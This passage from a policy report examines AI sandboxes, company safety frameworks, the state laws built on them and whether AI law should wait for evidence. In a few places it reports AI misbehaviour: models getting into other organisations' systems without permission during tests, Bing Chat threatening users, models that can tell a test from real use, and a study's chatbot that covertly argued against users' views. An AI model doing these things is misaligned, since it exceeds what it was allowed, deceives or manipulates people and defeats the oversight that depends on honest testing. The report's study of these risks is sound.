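No law has followed yet, which is unsurprising after two months. Utah's legislature normally meets from January to early March. If lawmakers waited for the full year's results, they could not act on them before the 2028 session, and a new law would probably take effect that May, for a total lag of about 1.6 years. They could act sooner on interim results, but the 2027 session begins only about three months after the first patient.

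### Britain's AI Airlock

The British medicines regulator, the MHRA, also oversees medical devices, including some AI software. Its AI Airlock sandbox tests how well the existing device rules fit such products. The pilot began in April 2024 with four case studies and ended in the spring of 2025. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025) came out that October, about 1.5 years after the pilot began. It recommended changes to the rules, but it is not formal guidance.

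The second phase, which began in April 2025, covered seven more products, including software that writes up clinical notes, helps diagnose cancer or detects eye disease. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* says the phase ended in May 2026, although the full report gives March. Across both phases, 11 developers worked with the regulator on seven regulatory problems.

Eleven products is a small sample, and the developers, who have an interest in which rules the MHRA relaxes, wrote the second phase's detailed case studies. The regulator also held workshops with doctors, academics and other outside experts, which should have helped to balance the developers' views.

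According to MHRA's *How the AI Airlock is charting a path for regulating AI* (2025), the agency passed the pilot's findings to a national commission on healthcare AI that had begun work on 26 September 2025. The commission published its 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026, and the government accepted them all less than four weeks later, in MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026). It is hard to tell how much the 11 products contributed, because the commission also drew on its own members' expertise.

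By early December 2026, the accepted recommendations had not led to any binding rule. The remaining steps could be fairly quick, because a 2021 act lets ministers amend the medical device regulations without a new statute. On the day the government responded, the MHRA opened applications for a third phase, on monitoring devices after they go on sale, according to the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026). Monitoring after sale is a sensible subject because makers keep updating the software.

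Two other British schemes are further from producing law. In 2025 the Financial Conduct Authority started AI Live Testing, which lets financial firms safely develop AI products that comply with its rules. In October 2025 the government announced plans for an AI Growth Lab, which would temporarily relax some rules for companies in fields such as healthcare, transport and manufacturing. Hodge reports that the lab would concentrate on industries where innovation may require changes to the law. That is the right target, because testing products that are already legal can't show whether a prohibition is necessary.

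### The SANDBOX Act

The United States has no national AI sandbox. In September 2025, Senator Ted Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act, a bill to create one. Companies would apply to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to waive or modify federal rules that hinder an AI product.

Supporters argue that many of these rules predate AI and block useful products for no good reason, and that a single office could remove the obstacles much faster than a dozen agencies could rewrite their own rules. The office would also report to Congress every year, and Congress could approve changes to the law by joint resolution.

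*Why the United States Needs Better-Designed AI Sandboxes* (Nabil, 2025), a National Taxpayers Union Foundation paper, supports sandboxes but criticizes the bill for defining success as jobs and growth. It argues that the purpose of a sandbox is to find out which rules need changing. Companies outside the sandbox would still have to obey rules that competitors inside it could ignore. Nabil also objects that the White House office is not a regulator and lacks the expertise of bodies such as the FDA, yet its director could overrule them on appeal.

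Nabil puts the maximum waiver at 12 years. That is longer than the EU will have taken to go from its questionnaire to its last high-risk duties, and most financial sandboxes allow between six months and two years. A company with a 12-year exemption has little reason to want the rule changed, since the change would help its competitors. Nabil recommends waivers of one or two years, separate sandboxes for each sector, and regular reviews that feed directly into agencies' rules. Nabil considers annual reports and joint resolutions too infrequent and too cumbersome.

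The American record supports some of this caution. At least ten states created sandboxes for financial technology, but several had admitted no firms by late 2021. Arizona had admitted 11 and Hawaii 16, while Britain had admitted more than 100 and Hong Kong more than 200. Utah's sandbox for legal services did better, with 31 firms in its first year, which Nabil attributes partly to clearer rules on who could join. The federal consumer finance regulator ended two similar schemes in 2022 and announced their return in 2025, after the presidency changed hands. A 12-year waiver would span several presidential elections, so a new administration could end it early.

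The Center for American Progress, a think tank on the left, is more hostile. Its *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse* (September 2026) argues that the bill would create an unprecedented mechanism for broad federal deregulation under the guise of promoting innovation. The two critics would probably disagree about how many federal rules are worth keeping, but both worry that the White House could suspend rules that Congress and the agencies had made. That objection would remain even if every sandboxed product turned out to be safe.

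### Comparing the lags

| Programme | Start | Main result | What followed | In force | Total lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU assessment list | June 2019 | July 2020 | Law, June 2024 | December 2027 and August 2028 | 8.4 and 9.1 years |
| Utah, mental health chatbots | July 2024 | No trial | Law, March 2025 | May 2025 | 0.8 years |
| UK AI Airlock | April 2024 | October 2025 | Recommendations, accepted October 2026 | | |
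| Spain's sandbox | 2025 | December 2025 | Guidelines | | |
| Utah, acne prescriptions | October 2026 | Due after October 2027 | None yet | | |

The EU's total lag is about ten times Utah's. The comparison is unfair to the EU, which was regulating AI across most of the economy in 27 countries, while Utah was regulating one kind of product in one state. Utah's figure also leaves out the time a proper trial would have taken. But the EU's commencement lag alone is more than four times Utah's entire process, and a broad law can take effect in stages. The AI Act's bans on certain practices took effect in February 2025, less than eight months after its adoption.

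In both cases where a law followed, politicians did not need the test to be convinced. The programmes that examined real AI products have so far produced only reports, guidelines and recommendations. It is too early to fault them for this, since the AI Airlock has been running for about 2.7 years and the Individual Budgets pilot had not published its main result by that age.

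## Have AI companies' voluntary safety practices served as pilots for law?

AI companies' voluntary safety practices have only partly served as pilots for law. Since 2023 the leading companies have written safety frameworks, which set out how they test their models for dangerous abilities and what they will do if they find any. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws requiring companies to publish such frameworks, and California's took effect only 2.3 years after the first framework appeared. But nobody had measured whether the frameworks made AI safer, and all three states left out the companies' most demanding promise, to stop if they could not control the risks.

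### What a safety framework contains

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made commitments to the White House. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #16* notes that these were non-binding and covered only models more powerful than those already available. That September Anthropic published the first full safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Later that month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies from four regions pledged to publish their own frameworks. In the extreme case, according to the British minister quoted in ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety*, they would not develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not reduce enough.

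A typical framework starts with a particular danger, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. The company describes how capable a model would have to be for the danger to become serious, and which tests would detect that capability. It then lists the safeguards it would add at that point, such as filters that block dangerous requests and tighter security against theft of the model. This is close to a trigger rule, except that the company sets the threshold, runs the tests and can rewrite the framework.

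The frameworks changed what companies did. In 2025, several companies added safeguards against biological weapons, the kind of step their frameworks called for. Nobody knows whether those safeguards prevented any harm.

AI companies' voluntary safety frameworks were not, strictly speaking, a pilot. No government ran them, they had no end date, and nobody was collecting results to decide whether every company should have one. Most leading developers also adopted a framework within about two years, which left few companies to compare them with.

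### What the laws kept

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. A code of practice from July 2025 explains how they can do this, which includes writing a safety framework. Signing the code is voluntary, but the Act's requirements apply either way.

California passed its AI law on the second attempt. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, and asked for rules based on an empirical analysis of AI systems. He turned to a group of experts, whose *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Newsom signed the next bill, SB 53, on 29 September 2025. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains how the bill was narrowed. It dropped the requirement that companies be able to shut a model down completely, which critics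 had called technically infeasible. It also dropped a proposal to let the attorney general write further rules. Instead, the state's Department of Technology will recommend changes to the legislature.

*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. Carnegie Endowment (2025) saw a similar shift from liability towards transparency in bills in New York and Michigan.

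The main duties in SB 53 apply to companies that train the largest models and earn more than $500 million a year. They must publish a framework, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state. The law lists the topics a framework must cover, most of which were already in the companies' own documents, but each company still chooses its thresholds and safeguards. If a company breaks its own framework, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, so a vague framework is legally safer than a strict one.

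New York and Illinois followed with similar laws:

| Duty | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Report serious incidents to the state | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Protect employees who report dangers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Undergo a yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Stop if the risks can't be reduced enough | No | No | No |

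Advocates had also pushed for audits in California and New York but lost, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. The accounting firm KPMG describes the Illinois audits as checks of compliance, and a company with a weak framework could comply with it fully. PYMNTS's *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Law Requiring Yearly LLM Audits* (2026) therefore overstates the law when it describes it as forcing the largest companies to prove that their systems are safe before release.

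### How long it took

Anthropic's framework of September 2023 can serve as the start. The main result is missing from the table because there wasn't one.

| State | Start | Main result | Rule adopted | Framework duty in force | Total lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | September 2023 | None | September 2025 | January 2026 | 2.3 years |
| New York | September 2023 | None | December 2025 | January 2027 | 3.3 years |
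| Illinois | September 2023 | None | July 2026 | January 2028 | 4.3 years |

Even the slowest of these was faster than Medicare's diabetes programme, which took 5.1 years. California's expert report, published in June 2025, is the closest thing to a main result. If it counts as one, the decision lag was about three months, compared with 5.6 years for Individual Budgets.

The delay between signing and taking effect grew with each state's law, from three months in California to a year in New York and 18 months in Illinois. Parts of the Illinois law apply a year earlier, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives January 2028 as the start date for both the framework and audit duties. MultiState notes that the Illinois delay gives auditors time to build expertise, which few have yet. If the doubling time METR measured for models released since 2023 holds,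 the length of tasks AI can complete would grow about 18-fold between the governor's signature and the start of the audit duty.

### Learning or copying?

Lawmakers had evidence that AI could be dangerous and that companies could write and publish safety frameworks without falling behind competitors. They had no measurements of what the frameworks achieved, because nobody had tested one. The California experts relied instead on empirical research, simulations and the history of other industries, which is a reasonable basis for requiring disclosure.

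The companies' voluntary frameworks mattered mainly because they showed that a legal duty to publish one was practical. That evidence has some value, since the FDA spent five years piloting a software scheme it had no power to introduce. The frameworks also made the law easier to pass, because a company that already publishes one can hardly call the duty impossible. But using voluntary practice as a pilot favours whatever companies already do. The duties that survived in California were mostly ones the leading developers had accepted, and the ones that were dropped would have cost them more.

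New York copied California's law, SB 53. Its legislature had passed a bill that differed markedly from SB 53 in definitions, duties and penalties, and Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it only if the legislature amended it, according to the privacy professionals' association IAPP. On 6 January 2026, legislators introduced amendments that brought the text into line with SB 53. California's law had been in force for five days, so New York can't have learned anything from how it worked. Illinois legislators sent their own version to the governor that June, less than six months after California's law took effect. The states that made arrest mandatory for domestic violence in the 1980s also moved too fast, but they had one randomised trial to cite.

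Copying lets a company write one framework for three states. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that all three laws also let companies meet some duties by following an equivalent federal standard, if Congress ever creates one. But copying makes it harder to find out what works. The same few companies are subject to all the laws, and a company that changes its models for California changes them for everyone, so no state can serve as a comparison group. An article in Lawfare argues that state AI laws without an expiry date or regular review aren't really experiments, but counts SB 53 as an exception because officials must regularly reassess its definitions.

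### A law meant to produce evidence

Supporters of SB 53 reply that the law is supposed to produce the missing evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report published about a year after SB 53 passed, describes a dilemma in which governments may lock in rules that don't work if they act early, but leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 lets the companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own safety measures, but requires them to disclose the evidence so that officials can check it.

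The argument is good, but it can't yet be judged by results. The Carnegie report is a guide to implementing the law. California still has to settle which companies the law should cover, how detailed a framework must be, and how officials should sort through incident reports. The state also needs more people who can evaluate AI systems, enough information about serious incidents, and a plan for AI that fully automates its own research. The first official summary of incidents is due from January 2027.

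Some contributors also have ties to the AI companies they assess. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, for example, co-led the expert group behind "trust but verify" and has since joined Anthropic.

The American Enterprise Institute usually favours lighter regulation, but its *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three state laws and reaches a similar conclusion. It calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. Agreement between the two is a good sign that the laws will survive politically, but it is little evidence of whether frameworks reduce risk.

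### When a company takes back a promise

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause even if its competitors did not. *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that critics still held this against the company in November. A company that pauses alone may let less careful rivals take the lead, which is a serious argument for the change. But a promise to pause matters most when pausing would put the company at a disadvantage, and Anthropic dropped its promise before it was tested.

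SB 53 had been in force for less than two months when Anthropic changed its framework, and it did not prevent the change. The law lets a company weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. If California had written the Seoul pledge into the statute, Anthropic would have had to ask the legislature to change it. The law would also have made binding a promise that no company had yet had to keep.

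*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems without permission during tests. OpenAI and Meta disclosed similar incidents. All three companies had safety frameworks, which did not prevent these incidents. The frameworks may still have reduced their number, and a company that monitors its models well will also discover more of its own accidents.

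### Which federal steps are binding?

None of the federal steps of 2026 listed here binds an AI company.

| Step | Date | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order on AI security | 2 June 2026 | Federal agencies |
| Framework for reviewing new models | August 2026 | Nobody |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | 29 September 2026 | Nobody |
| Deadlines under the accord | 3 December 2026 | Nobody |

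The June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary scheme under which developers can give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, mainly by their hacking ability. The order rules out using this part of it to require a licence or any other approval.

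According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), such a scheme could miss risks if major developers declined to take part, officials defined the covered models too narrowly, or 30 days was too short to find the problems. The briefing also mentions that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities. Companies that volunteer for review therefore know that the government may still act.

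The review could have been a useful pilot. Officials would examine each new model before release, and Congress could learn how often they found problems and what the companies did about them. But the administration chose not to publish the framework that the companies agreed to in August. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports that the framework seems to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A critic at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime".

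The coalition letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) asked President Trump to release the framework. Its 28 signatories included the left-leaning Center for American Progress and the conservative Americans for Prosperity. They argued that members of Congress needed to see the framework while working on binding rules. Keeping the tests secret makes sense because publishing them could help attackers, but there is much less reason to keep secret the rules about who takes part.

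Next, in the September accord, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to four layers of oversight: controls on their models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn these measures into law. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding".

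The accord originally had no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have now agreed to set up the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for their controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have the board committee hold its first review by the same date.

### Evaluators inside the companies

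Anthropic and OpenAI have gone further than the accord by letting outsiders work inside their companies. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six people from METR had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can insist on narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

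In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Outside evaluation is the voluntary practice most likely to yield findings a legislature could use, because evaluators can see what a company does as well as what it promises in its framework. Redactions could still remove the most useful parts, as they did from METR's October assessment of Anthropic.

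Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. The two have similar access, but a bank can't send its examiners away, and their agency can order the bank to change. An AI company that disliked its evaluators' findings could decline to renew the arrangement, and it would violate SB 53 only if its own framework had promised to keep them.

### A first draft of law, or a substitute for it

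In 2023 the Center for AI Safety welcomed the White House commitments and hoped they would lead to binding ones. The state laws partly fulfilled that hope, since legislators based the laws' central duty on what companies were already doing.

The Federation of American Scientists' *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (2026) acknowledges that voluntary rules are quick to write and easy to change, and that companies are less likely to fight rules they helped design. But it warns that governments may leave voluntary rules in place indefinitely and end up with a decade of commitments that nobody can enforce. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the accord but called it only "a start". David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, which suggests he saw less need for further action.

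Self-regulation can move faster than law, as its defenders argue. The accord's signatories promised to hire outside auditors within about three months, whereas Illinois gave companies 18 months to prepare for compulsory audits. But companies can withdraw a promise as easily as they make it. Federal policy made by executive order has been nearly as unstable. President Biden followed the 2023 commitments with an order that October, and Trump revoked it less than 15 months later.

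Audits may be the best chance for voluntary practice to work as a pilot. The six companies should have outside auditors a full year before the Illinois duty begins, which leaves time to find out what an audit costs, what it catches and whether companies fix the problems. Illinois could then adjust its law before January 2028, but only if the auditors publish their findings during 2027. The companies have not set a deadline for the audits.

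## Should AI law wait for evidence?

Whether AI law should wait for evidence depends on what the law would do. A rule that makes AI companies report accidents needs little evidence, because it does little damage if it proves unnecessary and it produces evidence itself. Banning or limiting a product requires much more evidence, unless the harm is growing quickly or nobody could undo it. California, New York and Illinois therefore had a better case for acting without test results when they required safety frameworks than they would have had if they had banned a model.

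### Three dilemmas

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in 1980 that early on, when people could still control a technology, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify doing so. By the time the harm is obvious, "control has become costly and slow" (both quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). One reason, according to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, is that people and institutions have by then arranged their affairs around the technology, and those who benefit from it resist change.

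Genus and Stirling complain that scholars often cite the dilemma but neglect Collingridge's answer to it. He advised choosing options whose mistakes people can discover quickly and correct cheaply, a test that also works for laws. He thought nuclear power stations and the space shuttle failed it because they took so long to build and cost so much.

Gary Marchant, an American law professor, defines the pacing problem in ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018) as a situation "where the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation". Technology Liberation Front's *Three short responses to the pacing problem* (2018) quotes a stronger version by the writer Larry Downes, in which technology changes exponentially but legal systems change only incrementally.

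Marchant also argues that American legislatures, agencies and courts have themselves become slower. He gives clean air law as one example in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011). Congress tied the duty to reduce ozone pollution to a particular limit, although the same statute told the environmental regulator to revise that limit periodically. Once the regulator revised the limit, enforcing the duty as written would have been absurd.

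A parliament that could pass laws overnight would solve the pacing problem but not the Collingridge dilemma, because it would still not know which laws to pass.

The third dilemma is specific to AI. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science written with guidance from more than 100 experts, calls it the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve rapidly, but evidence about their risks appears slowly and is hard to assess. Governments therefore face the choice that supporters of SB 53 described, between locking in rules that don't work and leaving people exposed to serious harm. The report recommends no particular policy, but it says AI models have become better at telling a test from real use, so a test before release may miss a dangerous ability. Waiting may therefore bring less clarity than governments hope.

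### What waiting costs

A small model makes the trade-off easier to see. Suppose a government is considering a rule for some AI product, and there is a 30% chance that the country needs it. If so, doing without it causes 10 units of harm a year. If not, having it costs 5 units a year in paperwork and lost benefits. The expected costs are:

waiting = 0.3 × 10 = 3 a year

acting = 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 a year

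Waiting wins narrowly. But suppose the harm doubles every year:

| Year | Harm if the country needs the rule | Expected cost of waiting | Expected cost of acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 20 | 6 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 40 | 12 | 3.5 |
| Total | 70 | 21 | 10.5 |

Waiting still leads to a smaller loss than acting in the first year, so this is an argument only against long waits. Waiting five years would lead to a loss of 93, compared with 17.5 for acting, and Britain took more than five years to legislate after the Individual Budgets result.

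Harm may not grow as the model assumes, even though the length of the tasks AI can complete has been doubling in months. The model also assumes that a government can drop an unnecessary rule as soon as it learns the truth, that it learns equally fast with or without the rule, and that somebody knows the values to put into the model. Much of the debate about AI law is over these assumptions.

### Rules that are hard to repeal

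Thierer (2022), in *Governing Emerging Technology*, writes of the "near-permanence of regulation". In the model, acting costs 3.5 for every year the rule stays in force. If three years of waiting would settle the question, at a cost of 21, waiting costs less than acting whenever an unnecessary rule would last more than six years. Many unnecessary rules last longer than that. For example, the United States limited short selling for 69 years before the SEC's pilot led to repeal.

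Supporters of a high standard of evidence for AI rules differ in how much they ask for. Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued in 2024 that policymakers should have strong evidence of a risk before they pursue "highly committal policy". Martin Casado, of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wanted governments to first establish the marginal risk, meaning the danger that AI adds to that of existing computer systems. It is sensible to consider marginal risk, since a chatbot that repeats what anyone can find in a library may add very little danger.

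In *Law Proofing the Future*, law professor Dickinson (2026) goes further and doubts that AI needs much new law. Dickinson describes a cycle that began with the printing press, in which people marvel at a new technology, then fear it, then regulate it. Legislators have to guess where the technology is going, and they write down answers "before the questions have even stabilized". The rules can then lock in early designs, and cumbersome procedures discourage agencies from updating them.

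Large companies also have the most to gain from shaping the rules. A rule that costs voters a few cents each gives them little reason to fight it, but it may be worth millions to a company whose smaller rivals can't afford to comply. Dickinson would rather leave most disputes to general laws on fraud, contracts and compensation for injury, which judges can extend case by case and which have already survived several waves of new technology.

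But courts usually award compensation only after somebody has been hurt and can show who was responsible. That may work when a chatbot defames someone, but it works badly if a model helps cause an epidemic, because no company could pay for the damage. The slowness of agencies is not a clear argument for restraint either, since an agency that takes years to correct a rule will also take years to write one when the need is clear.

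The worry about large companies is well founded, but in California the industry mostly lobbied for a weaker law, and the main duties in SB 53 do not apply to smaller rivals.

Thierer's second-best option is soft law, such as guidelines and codes of conduct that courts don't directly enforce. But companies can abandon such commitments, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause.

### Does law always lag?

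Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, is sceptical of the idea that law is always losing a race with technology. The image treats both as things whose progress one can measure, and many inventions need no new law. The electric can opener didn't. When a new technology does cause legal trouble, Bennett Moses finds that the trouble takes one of four forms, and the pilots and sandboxes of recent years supply an example of each:

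| Legal problem | Example |
|---|---|
| A new activity may need its own rule | AI that could help someone make a biological weapon |
| Nobody is sure how an existing rule applies | The 302 questions from firms that Japan's economy ministry had answered by March 2026 |
| An existing rule covers too much or too little | Korean privacy law, which restricted robot developers' use of unblurred video |
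| An existing rule rests on an outdated premise | American reviews of medical devices one product at a time, which suit software badly |

Evidence about future harm matters most for the first of these. An official can resolve uncertainty with a letter, and a legislature can see that a rule rests on an outdated premise without running a trial. A government that says it is waiting for evidence on AI as a whole may therefore be putting off many decisions that don't depend on that evidence.

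Legislators often try to make a statute last by not mentioning particular technologies. Bennett Moses argues that careful wording alone can't do this, and that agencies, courts and law reform bodies have to keep adapting the rules.

*Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) reports similar findings from a 2024 survey of 29 European AI experts. They broadly agreed that whether AI rules stay useful will depend more on how governments implement and enforce them than on their scope or technical detail. This was a forecast, since nobody had yet enforced the EU's AI Act, and few of the experts came from industry.

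### Laws that produce evidence

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that demanding too much evidence before passing any law makes the evidence harder to get. They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do, from process rules, which govern how developers do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition facts on the packet is a process rule. They think thin evidence can be a good reason to postpone a ban but is a reason to adopt process rules sooner.

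They propose 15 goals for such rules, most of which require companies to document something. Developers might have to register their most capable models with the government, for example, or record how they would shut one down. The table compares the position on four of the goals in February 2025, according to Casper and colleagues, with the American state laws passed since then:

| Goal | EU, February 2025 | US, February 2025 | US state laws by late 2026 |
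|---|---|---|---|
| Plans to reduce risks | Yes | No | California, New York, Illinois |
| Incident reporting | Yes | No | California, New York, Illinois |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No | California, Illinois |
| Independent risk assessments | Partly | No | Illinois, as compliance audits from 2028 |

None of the seven jurisdictions that Casper and colleagues examined let courts compare a company's safety documents with those of its competitors. Allowing that comparison would make careless paperwork risky for companies.

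The case for these rules rests on the claim that waiting does not automatically give a government more evidence. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, an assistant that sometimes threatened its users. The company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had caused it. Lawyers also advise companies to avoid writing down the dangers of their products, because an opponent could use a document such as an engineer's email to a supervisor about a flaw to win a case in court.

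A duty to document risks would also help the courts that Dickinson wants to rely on. To apply general law, judges have to learn what a company knew, and companies have a reason not to record it.

Casper and colleagues also compare today's calls for evidence with those of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries. They print three quotations without their sources, which are hard to guess. In one, a doctor told Congress in 1965 to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". In another, from 1990, a scientist called climate research too uncertain to justify drastic action. The third comes from a 2024 letter by members of Congress who opposed California's first AI safety bill. They add that the 2024 article on evidence-based policy did not disclose the company ties of five of its 17 authors.

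The comparison with tobacco companies is a fair warning about motives, but it doesn't show who is right. They were disputing existing evidence of deaths, and there is no comparable record for the worst harms people fear from AI. People without a financial interest also ask for more evidence, and they can be right, as Sherman and Berk were about compulsory arrest.

One objection to Casper and colleagues' proposal is that its duties would burden developers. They reply that documentation costs far less than a ban, and that the largest companies have already promised to do the most demanding parts. This reply is weaker for small companies, which have made no such promises and have fewer staff to do the work, so the duties should apply only above a threshold. Computing power and cost are poor measures of risk, but the resulting mistakes usually just create some unnecessary paperwork.

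The other objection is that information gathered today will lead to stricter rules tomorrow. One reply is that this would happen only because someone found the information persuasive. That is partly convincing, but a frightening incident can also persuade legislators to pass a bad law.

The two camps are closer than they sound. Bommasani, the first author of the article that Casper and colleagues criticise, was also a lead writer of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which recommends several kinds of "evidence-generating policy". The report accepts a wide range of evidence, arguing that the science of testing AI is too immature for the standards of medicine, where randomised trials often come first. It also suggests that incident reports could let regulators deal with some risks under their existing powers, which should appeal to anyone who shares Dickinson's dislike of new rules.

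Suppose, in the model, that a reporting duty costs 0.5 a year and reveals within one year whether the country needs the stronger rule. When harm doubles yearly, the expected cost over three years is 4.5, of which 3 is the first year's harm and 1.5 is the reports. Acting at once costs 10.5 and waiting costs 21. But if the answer takes two years, the expected harm rises to 9 and the total to 10.5, the same as acting at once. A reporting law is therefore worth much less if nobody reads the reports or the legislature takes years to respond.

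Substantive rules can make evidence harder to gather. France's income top-up and California's small classes left researchers without a comparison group, and an AI law will do the same if it applies to every company at once instead of in stages.

### Harm that nobody can undo

For some harms, evidence would come too late to be useful. If an AI system helped someone start a pandemic, the government would learn only afterward that it had needed a rule. The case for acting early on such risks is that a legislature can repeal a mistaken rule, however slowly, but can't reverse a catastrophe. The California report accepts that powerful AI could cause irreversible harm, but notes that experts disagree about how likely it is.

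A clean record is weak evidence against a rare disaster. Casper and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. Nine successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate as high as about 28% per flight. Forecasts can also be worth acting on. Casper and colleagues quote the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, who describe how scientists predicted damage to the ozone layer before anyone had detected it, and how the prediction prompted people to look for it.

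Adding a possible disaster to the model can make acting better than waiting. Suppose ordinary harm stays at 10 a year, as in the earlier version, but if the country needs the rule, each year without it also brings a 1% chance of a disaster costing 1,000. This adds 0.3 × 0.01 × 1,000 = 3 to the yearly cost of waiting, doubling it to 6, so acting is clearly better at 3.5. If the chance is 0.1%, waiting costs 3.3 and is still slightly cheaper. The choice depends on whether the yearly risk is 1% or 0.1%, and nobody can reliably tell the difference for an event that has never happened.

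Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, object that it is meaningless to estimate the probability of a disaster from human-level AI, because there are no past cases to calibrate the estimate. They may be right, but a government still has to decide whether to wait. In the version where harm doubles for three years, waiting is better only if the chance that the country needs the rule is below about 18%, so a government that waits is acting as though the chance is that low. If harm stays constant, the threshold is one in three, and raising the estimate from 30% to 35% would change the answer.

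The stronger objection is that this reasoning could justify restricting almost anything, since people can imagine a disaster from any technology. Restrictions can also cause irreversible harm, for instance by delaying a medical system that would have saved lives. So the argument needs some specific reason to take the danger seriously, such as the results of the tests that led AI companies to add safeguards against biological weapons in 2025.

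Even then, Collingridge's test favours the rule that is easiest to correct. A temporary limit on the few most capable AI models would be easier to correct than a permanent regime for the whole industry, and it would leave most companies free to carry on. The limit would need to expire on a set date unless legislators renewed it. Otherwise, an unnecessary limit could easily last more than six years, after which waiting would have been the better choice in the model.

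## How can a test yield usable evidence sooner?

Evaluators can get evidence sooner mainly by enrolling more cases each month. They can also stop as soon as the answer is clear, if they fixed the stopping rule before they began. Neither method speeds up a harm that takes years to appear.

### From first participant to paper in five months

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested whether a chatbot could change its users' politics without their noticing. They built a chatbot and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota by email. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups used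 an unmodified chatbot, and at the end one of these groups had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| Enrolment opens | 22 June 2026 |
| Random assignment | 4 August |
| Eight-week test ends | 28 September |
| Final survey closes | 1 October |
| Paper published | 25 November |

The trial took a little over three months, from the first enrolment to the final survey. The pilot length, which is measured until publication, was just over five months, compared with 35 months for Individual Budgets. The researchers controlled the chatbot and could measure the outcome with a short survey, which most policy evaluators can't do. But the speed is not unusual for research on AI persuasion. One team at the British government's AI Security Institute ran dozens of studies with over 80,000 participants in two years, according to the institute's *What have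 we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026).

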